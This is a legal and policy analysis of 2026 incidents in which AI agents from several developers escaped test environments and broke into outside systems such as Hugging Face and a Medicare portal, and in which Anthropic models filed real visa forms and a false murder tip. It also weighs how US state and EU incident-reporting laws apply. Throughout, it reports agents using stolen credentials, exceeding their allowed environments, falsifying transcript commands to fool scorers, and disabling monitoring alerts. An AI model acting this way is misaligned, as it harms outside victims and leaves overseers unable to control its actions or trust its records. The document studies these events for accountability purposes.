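On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public email address. The TechRadar column gives the time from breach to notice as 84 days. If both accounts are right, OpenAI discovered the intrusion around 10 August and gave notice around 10 September. These dates are calculated from secondary accounts and could be off by some days.

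OpenAI has since apologised and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting until its own investigation was complete. This part of the account is fairly reliable, because companies have little reason to invent such an admission. The extent of the breach is less clear. Fischer and Presta observe that most of the year's reported attacks exposed no personal data, but they do not say whether that holds for Medicare.

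OpenAI knew whom it had affected and emailed them, but a message to a public inbox may sit unread for days, a problem that did not arise in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI would have complied as soon as it sent the email if the rule required only that notice be sent, but not if the rule specified which office to notify and through which channel.

Engadget reports that OpenAI's agents also broke into RubyGems, the community-run service that distributes Ruby software, in May, two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, and that OpenAI revealed it only later. RubyGems, like PyPI, supplies code to many other systems, so an intrusion there could in principle spread much further than one into a single company.

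### Visa forms and a murder tip: not computer intrusions

On 9 October Anthropic published a second report, on a wider range of unintended actions. In the two that attracted the most attention, the models used public web forms that accept submissions from anyone, and no security measures failed.

**Visa applications (not an intrusion).** Anthropic gave a model a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports 20 such submissions. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. It said its systems had not been compromised.

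Sources disagree about when the applications were filed. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) places them in May and August 2026. *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (PJ Media, 2026) cites a State Department official who dated 19 applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026. Hoefer gives the months without a year. PJ Media is a partisan outlet, but it cites an official and breaks the total down, and Cross writes for a minor site, so the earlier date deserves to be taken seriously. Anthropic contacted officials on 8 October 2026, about two months after the August applications if they were filed in 2026, or about 14 months after if they were filed in 2025.

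**False tip to the Philadelphia police (not an intrusion).** At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a police website that collects information about unsolved murders. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. According to Anthropic's report, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit filling in forms.

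The Philadelphia police website flagged the AI model's false homicide tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. FOX 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website* explains that department staff read every tip, so a person would have reviewed it even if the filter had missed it. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and met them the next day. In a statement reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic discovered the submission, which it reported to the police nine days later.

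A trigger based on unauthorised entry would miss both events. The possible harm came from a false statement in an official process. A believable tip about a real murder, for example, could have sent detectives after an innocent person. Hoefer argues that the visa applications look like the control incidents that US agencies have since defined, because the model left the practice environment its developer had assigned. The tip is harder to classify because Anthropic's instructions permitted form submissions. The model arguably broke no rule it had been given, and the problem was the tip's content.

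The October report also covered conduct closer to an intrusion. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes *The New York Times* as reporting that Anthropic's agents had tried to gain access to a range of government websites.

### How the cases came to be known

Hugging Face found the intruder and went public before the developer did, but none of the outside parties described above did so. The companies that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and the Philadelphia police had a spam entry but could not have guessed its origin. If victims rarely notice, the known cases are largely those that a developer or a tester looked for and was willing to publish, and a developer that never searched its transcripts would appear to have had none.

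Anthropic first searched security tests in which internet access was supposed to be off, and found three intrusions. It then extended the search to tests with deliberate internet access, looking first for events as serious as those three. PJ Media quotes the company as saying it has found no more. Anthropic then looked for milder cases, and found most of the incidents in its October report that way. The later disclosures are milder partly because the company had already searched for the serious ones, so they are poor evidence that models were behaving better by autumn.

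Companies also differed in their willingness to publish. Google said nothing publicly until a newspaper asked. According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Irregular declined to say whether there were incidents beyond those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had announced, and gave no total in its later post. Irregular wrote in that post that it had waited for public comments from all the relevant customers, but The Record's coverage names only three developers, and Google, which Irregular had told in late July, had not yet commented publicly. Elsewhere in the post, Irregular wrote more accurately that "some of the relevant parties" had needed time for their disclosures.

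The true number of cases is therefore unknown. The TechRadar columnist counts roughly 30 accounts from four developers between July and October and thinks the real figure is over 80, but this is a personal tally by someone in the security business. In Anthropic's first review, about one run in 23,500 involved an intrusion, but that rate applies to one company's security tests, and it would be a mistake to extrapolate it to the whole industry. ComplexDiscovery, which covers the incidents for legal and security teams, adds a case at the developer Moonshot AI and warns against treating the summer's disclosures as four instances of the same escape, because the failures behind them differed.

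The evidence is strongest where a second party with its own records has commented publicly. The Philadelphia police can confirm when the tip arrived and what happened to it, and the State Department has confirmed the visa applications, though the year remains unclear. In the AISI case, both the tester and one of the developers have published accounts. The evidence is weaker in the Irregular cases because the victims are mostly anonymous, and the developers and Irregular, which do business with one another, share an interest in describing what happened as "misconfiguration". Anthropic said in July that it was arranging for METR to review its transcripts, which would help verify its own three incidents but not the others.

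In the table, "notice" means notice to the outside party unless the entry says otherwise, and a dash means the accounts above do not give the date. The last two rows list the events that were not computer intrusions.

| Developer and outside party | Phase and tester | Reported harm | Discovered by | Event | Discovery | Notice | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | Testing; Anthropic with Irregular | Credentials and several hundred database rows taken; malicious package ran on 15 systems; one application compromised | Anthropic | From April | 24 July | 27 July; one organisation not reached by 30 July | 30 July |
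| OpenAI: one website | Testing; Irregular | Entry and use of credentials; no effect found beyond the site's data | Irregular | – | By 29 July | Given, date unknown; OpenAI told 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta: one company | Testing; Irregular | Entry; nothing further reported | Probably Irregular | – | By late July | Given, date unknown | By 7 August |
| Google: three companies | Testing; Irregular | Entry; reportedly no information retrieved | Irregular | May | By late July | Given, date unknown; Google told late July | 18 September |
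| OpenAI and an unnamed developer: outside online services | Testing; AISI | Misuse of an exposed token, unsanctioned accounts; no lasting effect reported from OpenAI's model | AISI | From 25 July | 28 July | OpenAI told 3 August | 4 August |
| OpenAI: Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Training or testing; OpenAI | Entry; extent unclear | OpenAI | 18 June | About 10 August | About 10 September | By 23 September |
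| **Not an intrusion.** Anthropic: US State Department | Testing; Anthropic | 20 incomplete visa applications, none processed | Anthropic | May 2026, and August of 2025 or 2026 | – | 8 October | 9 October |
| **Not an intrusion.** Anthropic: Philadelphia police | Testing; Anthropic | False murder tip, stopped as spam | Anthropic | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

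## State laws in the United States applied to the Hugging Face intrusion

California's SB 53 had been in force for just over six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It came closer than any other American law to requiring OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, to report the intrusion, but California officials concluded that no report was required. Three of the law's four grounds for reporting require serious harm, and the officials were plainly right that the intrusion did not meet them. The fourth, which covers models that deceive their developer, is a closer question, and the state has not publicly explained its reasoning on it.

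### Duties, clocks and penalties in SB 53

The reporting duty falls on every frontier developer. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the 10^26-operation threshold, and a company is covered as soon as it begins training such a model. The duty applies whether or not the developer has released the model, and Cal OES's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. OpenAI's research prototype therefore fell within the law if enough computation went into training it, even though the company never meant to release it.

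"Large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send Cal OES summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The Act's fines apply only to this group, so a smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would be breaking the law without risking a fine.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to send Cal OES an ordinary report. The report needs only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and a note on any internal use. The developer may amend it later but doesn't have to. If there is imminent physical danger, the developer must notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Act doesn't require the developer to warn the victim.

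*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an Institute for Law & AI analysis, calls these contents "the scantest of information". It lists a dozen questions policymakers would want answered about the Hugging Face case, including how hard the test environment was to escape and whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before. A date and a brief summary would answer almost none of them.

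Reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also produce an annual summary with anonymised totals. Until then, an outsider can learn that a company filed a report only if the company or the state discloses it.

The maximum penalty for a large developer that fails to report is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The same maximum applies to a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes a misleading statement about it. In February 2026, a watchdog, the Midas Project, claimed that OpenAI had released a model without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required (Fortune, 2026). Frameworks must also address the risk that a model used internally will circumvent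 oversight, so the July intrusion could raise a question under the Act's framework provisions even if no report was due.

Before SB 53 took effect, the advocacy group ARI argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the Act provides no systematic way to check compliance, which leaves the state to rely on press coverage, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The Hugging Face case fits that description, because California learned of it from the companies' public statements.

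### The three limbs that depend on harm

The first limb covers theft of a frontier model's weights or tampering with them, and the third covers loss of control. Both apply only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has reported any physical harm. The first limb would not apply even without that condition, because the companies' accounts do not describe the agents taking or altering a frontier model's weights.

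The third limb covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, a condition that late amendments added to the bill, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Without that condition, the limb would have applied if a badly contained test counts as a loss of control, and OpenAI would have found that hard to deny given its own language. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's later complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Even if all of those cases were losses of control in the legal sense, the third limb would require reports only of those that caused death or injury.

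The second limb covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The Act defines such a risk by its size and by the model's conduct. The size is the threshold described earlier, 50 people or $1 billion, and a single incident must exceed it. The conduct must be one of the following:

- expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, with no meaningful human oversight
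- evading the control of the developer or user

The July intrusion was a cyberattack that no human supervised, and arguably an evasion of control as well, but it caused too little damage to qualify under the Act. The Act counts intangible property, so the total might include stolen code and data, though not a fall in a company's share price. Nothing published about Hugging Face's losses suggests a figure anywhere near the $1 billion threshold.

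### Deception of the developer

The fourth limb does not require injury or financial loss. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, and the deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The argument that the intrusion met this test begins with the altered records. About 7% of the agents that METR and Redwood Research examined had falsified a command in their transcripts at least once. Transcripts are one of the main ways a developer monitors its agents, and displaying a false command is deceptive in any ordinary sense. The Act refers to "techniques", so it arguably doesn't matter whether the trick fooled anyone. It also may not matter that the agents were thinking of an automated scorer, because a scorer in OpenAI's test would belong to OpenAI, and deceiving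 a company's checking software is a way of deceiving the company.

The exception for evaluations does not clearly help OpenAI. It covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer, and ExploitGym tested hacking skill. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, published in July, therefore reads too much into the text when it states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena also think the exception probably doesn't apply, because the test was not designed to produce an attack on a real company. OpenAI could reply that running a hacking test without filters encourages models to defeat controls, but the models were meant to defeat controls in the practice targets, not in OpenAI's own network or records.

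The definition of catastrophic risk lists unsupervised cyberattacks among the possible causes of mass harm, and several hundred agents had just carried one out against a company whose services many others depend on. OpenAI called the incident a warning shot. Its representative John Lindsay told California legislators that it was a real-world example of AI enabling attacks from start to finish without human involvement, according to the machine-made transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). This limb requires evidence of increased risk, and OpenAI's own description of the incident provides some of that evidence.

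The opposing argument is that the intrusion did not involve deceiving the developer, and that the altered transcripts were too minor to qualify. The agents got into Hugging Face by using stolen credentials and exploiting software flaws. If that deceived anyone, it was Hugging Face, and the provision requires deception of the developer. The altered transcripts were small trials aimed at a scoring check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include. OpenAI's staff missed the intrusion because they failed to connect several warnings, and the published accounts don't attribute that failure to false records. On this reading, the deception itself must demonstrate the increased risk, and a few trial edits to a log do not demonstrate a danger to 50 lives.

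Arnold and Llerena, writing before the findings about the transcripts appeared, suggest another reading of the deception question, in which the agents simply used every available means to solve their task. They consider the requirement of increased catastrophic risk the hardest to satisfy. They concede that a greater ability to attack computers raises the possible consequences of a model's actions, but so do most improvements in AI, and the condition would exclude nothing if any improvement were enough. In their view, an intrusion with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of the mass harm that the statute describes.

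The case against applying the fourth limb is somewhat stronger, mainly because no link was established between the altered records and the attack. If investigators had found that agents falsified their transcripts to hide the intrusion from OpenAI's staff, the fourth limb would very probably have applied. Some uncertainty would remain, because the Act doesn't set a baseline for measuring the increase in risk or say how large an increase is material. The developer, which has an interest in the answer, must make that judgement first.

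A developer might also not yet have the evidence it needs to decide within 15 days whether its models deceived it. OpenAI identified its agents as the intruders on 20 July, but METR published the finding about altered transcripts 37 days later, on 26 August. Arnold and Llerena object to this part of the law because officials need a report to find out whether an event involved deception or signalled greater danger, yet the law requires a report only if it did.

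A later disclosure may test the limb better. The state's complaint refers to an early October report by OpenAI that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The limb covers interference with monitoring, and the exception for evaluations would not apply if those agents were doing ordinary work. The remaining questions would be whether the agents used deception and whether the conduct showed enough additional risk.

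### California's verdict and Scott Wiener's response

At a joint hearing of two California Assembly committees on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether Cal OES had received any reports through its SB 53 portal. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the agency's Homeland Security Division, said that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53's requirement. He had earlier told the committees that the incidents came to light through voluntary disclosure, not a reporting obligation.

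Snow did not go through the limbs or identify the threshold he meant. Bauer-Kahan responded with the law's thresholds as she understood them: computing power, money spent, death or injury to 50 people, and $1 billion in damage. Neither of them mentioned deception. The California State Assembly's staff briefing for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also omits it, describing reportable incidents as those resulting in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damages. Cal OES may have privately considered the fourth limb, which covers deception, but nobody discussed it at the hearing. It was the only limb under which OpenAI might have had to report. The evidence about altered transcripts was published 16 days after the hearing.

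There may also have been disagreement about whether the Act covered OpenAI's models. Bauer-Kahan said that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Snow told the hearing that after the incidents his agency had briefed frontier developers on their SB 53 obligations, which suggests that it regards them as covered. Lindsay said he could not yet classify the event legally. He said that judging whether there was a loss of control depends on factors such as whether the model was pursuing the objective it had been given and whether humans could contain it.

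A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This fairly describes the law's purpose, but it does not explain why the law did not cover an attack by the developer's own agents.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, became more critical of it over the summer. In July he told KQED that he still considered the law strong but that the work was unfinished. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier and broader bill, would have covered the intrusion because it offered several ways to trigger a report. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. A spokesperson for Newsom replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

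The Act provides for less updating than this implies. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year, but it can only recommend changes. Those definitions determine who is covered, and the required review does not include the definition of "critical safety incident". Cal OES may adopt rules that let developers comply through an equivalent or stricter federal standard, but each developer decides whether to use that option. The legislature would have to change the Act to make an intrusion like the one in July clearly reportable.

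Wiener's claim is plausible, though he was running for Congress and had an obvious interest in defending a bill that the governor had vetoed. SB 1047's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, and a critical failure of controls. Either would describe the July events more naturally than "deceptive techniques" does. But SB 1047 also required that such an event demonstrably increase the risk of mass harm, so OpenAI could have disputed the amount of risk under that bill too.

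### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315

New York's legislature passed the same broad trigger, but the state later dropped it. The version of the RAISE Act passed in June 2025 defined critical harm as at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. It would have required developers to report less serious events, such as autonomous behaviour outside a user's request, failures of controls and several others, if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. In New York the governor can ask for changes to a bill before signing it. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, noted in October that such changes could bring the Act closer to SB 53 and help answer complaints about a patchwork of state laws.

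Arnold and Llerena report that New York's final RAISE Act, California's SB 53 and Illinois' SB 315 define "critical safety incident" identically. New York allows 72 hours for a report, while California allows 15 days, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to an April 2026 legal summary on Mondaq. A new office called DIGIT will enforce New York's law.

Neither New York's law nor Illinois's would have changed the result in July. New York's was not yet in force, and its 72-hour deadline applies only if an incident meets the reporting trigger. In Illinois, OpenAI would have faced the same dispute over deception and catastrophic risk. Either state could still reach a different result in a future case, because Cal OES's reading of the definition does not bind it. An official in New York might decide that fooling an automated scorer counts as deceiving the developer, and a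 company operating nationally would then have to report there even if California did not require it.

The shared wording spares developers from tracking several definitions, but it also means that any gap in California's trigger is now in all three states' laws.

### OpenAI's proposed amendment

OpenAI asked California on 21 August to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the Act. OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined these incidents as conduct that could get past another party's security controls and expose that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

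SB 53 already covers models that a company uses only internally, so the more important changes are the duty to monitor and the new trigger. Monitoring matters because California's reporting period starts only when the developer discovers an incident.

OpenAI's proposed trigger would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, with no need to argue over whether it involved deception, loss of control or 50 deaths. It would also cover Anthropic's intrusion into a company's database. Google's three cases would probably qualify even though its models reportedly retrieved nothing, because the proposal covers conduct that "could" compromise information. But the trigger is limited to third parties, so it leaves out the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster, the altered transcripts, and a model that disables its developer's monitoring. The visa applications and the false murder tip would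 not qualify either, since the models bypassed no security controls. The definition fits the kind of incident that had already become public and embarrassing, but it is weaker on earlier signs inside a company.

| Version of the trigger | What the July intrusion would have to show | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as enacted | Injury, catastrophic harm, or deception of the developer that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Not reportable, with some doubt over deception |
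| SB 53 before its late amendments | Loss of control, without the condition of death or injury | Reportable, unless a containment failure is not a loss of control |
| SB 1047 and the 2025 version of the RAISE Act | Autonomous behaviour or failed controls, with evidence of an increased risk of mass harm | Arguably reportable |
| OpenAI's August proposal | Conduct that could defeat a third party's security and compromise its confidential information | Reportable |

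Arnold and Llerena would go further than OpenAI. They propose requiring a report when an event would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Their examples include unexpected behaviour, advanced ability in biology or computer security, and failures of a company's safeguards. Deception or loss of control would be sufficient for a report but not necessary. Because such a general standard would leave companies unsure of their duties, Arnold and Llerena want an agency with the power to write and revise detailed rules. California's Act gives Cal OES no such power over what triggers a report.

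OpenAI made its request ten days before 31 August, the California legislature's deadline for passing ordinary bills that year. Neither the Associated Press's account of the state's November lawsuit nor *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) mentions an amendment to SB 53.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* and IBTimes UK describe two claims, both based on law that is older and more general than SB 53. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other parties' systems without authorisation. The second claim is that OpenAI's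 unsafe development and testing amounts to a public nuisance. Neither account describes a claim that OpenAI failed to file a report under SB 53.

The state is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. Penalties against one defendant would reach SB 53's maximum fine for a single failure to report only after 400 proven violations. The orders are likely to matter more than the fines, because SB 53 sets no requirements for securing a test beyond those in the company's own framework.

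Bonta mainly argues that the intrusion was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also uses the word "foreseeable", but in reference to the risk of mass death or enormous damage. A court could agree that OpenAI should have foreseen the intrusion without deciding that it should have foreseen a catastrophe.

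The complaint also bears on the fourth limb. The Associated Press quotes it as alleging that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". This wording is close to the statutory language about deceptive techniques and monitoring, and it comes from the office that would have to sue over an unfiled report. Cal OES could accept that the models were deceptive and still find no materially increased catastrophic risk, so the allegation doesn't necessarily contradict the agency. But it makes a public explanation from Cal OES more desirable.

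OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to its own published investigations. No court has ruled on the allegations. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". That figure comes from OpenAI's own count of agents escaping its control and does not represent 80 confirmed attacks on outsiders.

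The lawsuit also shows how the state obtained information without a reporting duty. Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena in October. OpenAI at some stage told his office about the more than 80 cases, but Lecher reports that Bonta complained the company had not provided detailed information on dozens of them. An investigation gives the state powers that Cal OES lacks under SB 53, which lets the agency review a report but gives it no stated authority to demand more. However, an investigation begins only after officials know that something has gone wrong.

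### Models below the computing threshold

Another objection to these laws is that they leave out smaller models. SB 53 encourages but does not require reports about foundation models that fall below 10^26 operations. At the August hearing Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, said that one of the models in her company's incidents was not a frontier model, and asked whether the threshold should be lower. The distinction would matter little to a victim, because a smaller model can use a stolen password just as effectively.

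*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, by J. Nathan Matias and Baobao Zhang (2026) of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, makes a fuller case against relying on computing power. Summarising a memo addressed to New York, Matias and Zhang argue that a threshold based on training cannot account for agents, whose danger depends on their autonomy, their tools and where they are deployed. They cite a June 2026 experiment by University of Toronto researchers in which publicly available models running on local machines powered a worm, a program that spreads from one device to another, that adapted its strategy as it spread. They also note that developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the agents people downloaded were designed to run in unconstrained environments.

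Placing the reporting duty on the original developer also works poorly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer can't observe what happens on other people's machines, so a duty that begins when it discovers an incident will rarely apply. Matias and Zhang propose collecting reports from every company involved in deploying a model. The Irregular cases support this proposal even for closed models, because only the testing company could see the pattern.

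To improve the quality of reports, they also recommend common standards for reporting and analysing incidents, cheaper ways to file reports, and rules to document and limit conflicts of interest. They warn that reinforcement learning can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that no method reliably minimises this problem. If they are right, the fourth limb is even harder to apply, because a developer may rely partly on AI systems to determine whether its models deceived it.

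A wider duty would bring in many small companies and minor failures, and the summary does not include a severity threshold to keep the volume manageable. Extending coverage alone also would not have produced a report in July, because at least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was among the most capable in existence, and Cal OES's objection was that the event did not meet the threshold, though it is unclear which threshold it meant.

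## The European Union's serious-incident duty applied to the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI told the European Commission about the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026, but lawyers still disagree about whether the EU's AI Act required it to. California officials decided that their state's law did not cover the intrusion. In Europe, the answer depends on whether the intrusion caused one of the harms the Act lists and whether the Act applies to a model its developer is still testing. The Commission believes the Act can apply when a test goes this badly wrong, though its officials have described the conditions in different ways.

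### Four texts with different legal force

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the four kinds of harm described earlier. Article 55(1)(c) sets the reporting duty for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. These providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate (European Union, 2024).

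The duty to report serious incidents has been legally binding since August 2025, but the AI Office's powers to enforce it began only on 2 August 2026, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* In July, the office could ask OpenAI questions but could not compel answers. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), but GPT-5.6 Sol is too recent to qualify for that extension.

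Fischer and Presta report that the Commission's non-binding guidelines on general-purpose models count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, although the Act's own list does not mention them. The guidelines show how the regulator will probably read the Act, but a court could read it differently.

Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains the detailed rules on deadlines and reports. The Code is voluntary, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Article 55 lets providers rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. Meeting that standard would give a company a legal presumption of conformity. A signatory that ignores Commitment 9 doesn't automatically break the Act, but it gives up its simplest way to show compliance.

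The fixed deadlines described earlier come from the European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, which covers high-risk AI systems, a category the Act regulates according to use. The European Commission (2025) stated in its draft guidance on Article 73 that the guidance does not cover the separate duty in Article 55. A company that read only Article 73 could mistake its deadlines for the ones that bind it as a model provider, and would miss the Code's five-day period for cyberattacks.

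### What the Code requires a signatory to send

The Code's deadlines vary with the harm. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary of Commitment 9 by the law firm act legal, gives them as follows.

| Type of harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
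| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider must report a death or a disruption of infrastructure even if it has only reasonable grounds to suspect that its model was the cause.

The first report must cover seven points, to the best of the provider's knowledge:

- when the incident began and ended, at least approximately
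- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the evidence of the model's involvement
- what the provider has done or intends to do
- what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do

If the provider doesn't yet know something, it must record the gap. It must then update the AI Office every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report adds a root-cause analysis, covering the inputs that produced the model's behaviour and any safeguards that failed. The provider must keep its records for at least five years. It may group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest incident.

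Wei and Heim recommend this staged approach for severe incidents, and it suits the Hugging Face case well. If the five days ran from 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents, the first report was due on 25 July. By then OpenAI could name the victim, the models and the approximate dates. It could not yet reliably explain why the agents attacked, but the Code does not require a root-cause analysis in the first report. California's form requires much less and sets no date for a second report.

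The Code also requires the provider to report patterns connected with the incident, including data on near misses. The summary limits this item to patterns that the provider detects during post-market monitoring. OpenAI's earlier warnings came from its own research and testing, so the company could have left them out of its report, unless the account of the chain of events required it to mention the alert of 27 June.

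The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. act legal notes that the form has no field showing whether a report is a first notice, an update or the final version. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this to EU data protection law, under which reporting a data breach does not automatically lead to a penalty, but adds that nobody yet knows whether the principle will hold in practice.

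### Which harm the intrusion caused

Nobody died or was injured, so the first kind of harm is absent. Disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials, so the intrusion doesn't meet that test, even if a site that hosts AI models counts as critical infrastructure.

The intrusion arguably caused serious harm to property, given the stolen credentials and code and the cost of repairs. Unlike California's law, Article 3(49) doesn't state whether intangible property such as data counts. It also doesn't set a sum above which harm becomes serious. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms undefined or vague, and that industry has criticised it for this. A developer that estimates that its victim's loss was modest could conclude in good faith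 that it has nothing to report.

The fundamental-rights ground may be stronger. It covers infringements of EU obligations that protect such rights, such as those in data protection law. The agents read private datasets and copied some of the contents. If those datasets held personal information about people in the EU, the intrusion may have led to an infringement, but the companies' accounts don't establish whether they held any. It is also unclear whose obligation would have been at issue. Hugging Face has a duty to keep personal data secure, and OpenAI has a duty not to collect it without a legal basis. The definition probably covers a breach of either duty, because it includes harm that a system causes indirectly.

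Fischer and Presta write that the attack led to none of the four harms. They are right about death, injury and infrastructure, but they rule out harm to property and rights too quickly.

If the intrusion caused none of the four harms listed in the Act, the guidelines would still treat a cybersecurity breach as a serious incident, and the Code would still set a five-day deadline for reporting it. But neither text can add to a list that the EU's legislators adopted. One way to reconcile them with the Act is to read the five-day period as requiring a provider to report harm to property or rights sooner when a breach caused it than when something else did. On that reading, a breach that harms nobody doesn't trigger the duty. The five-day period could instead cover every serious breach, which is simpler for a signatory to follow and is probably what the Commission intends. OpenAI would then have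 owed a report under the Code whatever the datasets contained, but the AI Office would have trouble penalising it under the Act if it had sent none.

### Which model caused the harm

The definition refers to an AI system, while Article 55 binds companies that provide models. This mismatch probably doesn't matter here. An agent is a model connected to software tools, so each of OpenAI's agents was plausibly an AI system built on one of the company's models.

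It matters more that the unreleased research model, not the marketed GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out most of the intrusion. If the AI Office may count only what the marketed model did, the known harm is limited to running code on a server and copying some rows of a private dataset, which is harder to call serious. The whole intrusion counts if a marketed model's involvement is enough.

A third reading would make the division irrelevant. The reporting clause requires a provider to report "serious incidents" without specifying that they must involve the model that brought the company under Article 55. OpenAI was already a provider because of its marketed models, so it might have had to report a serious incident involving any of its models. This reading would suit the purpose of the rule, since an intrusion by a prototype does the victim no less harm. But it fits awkwardly with the article's other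 duties, which concern particular models and their risks.

### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

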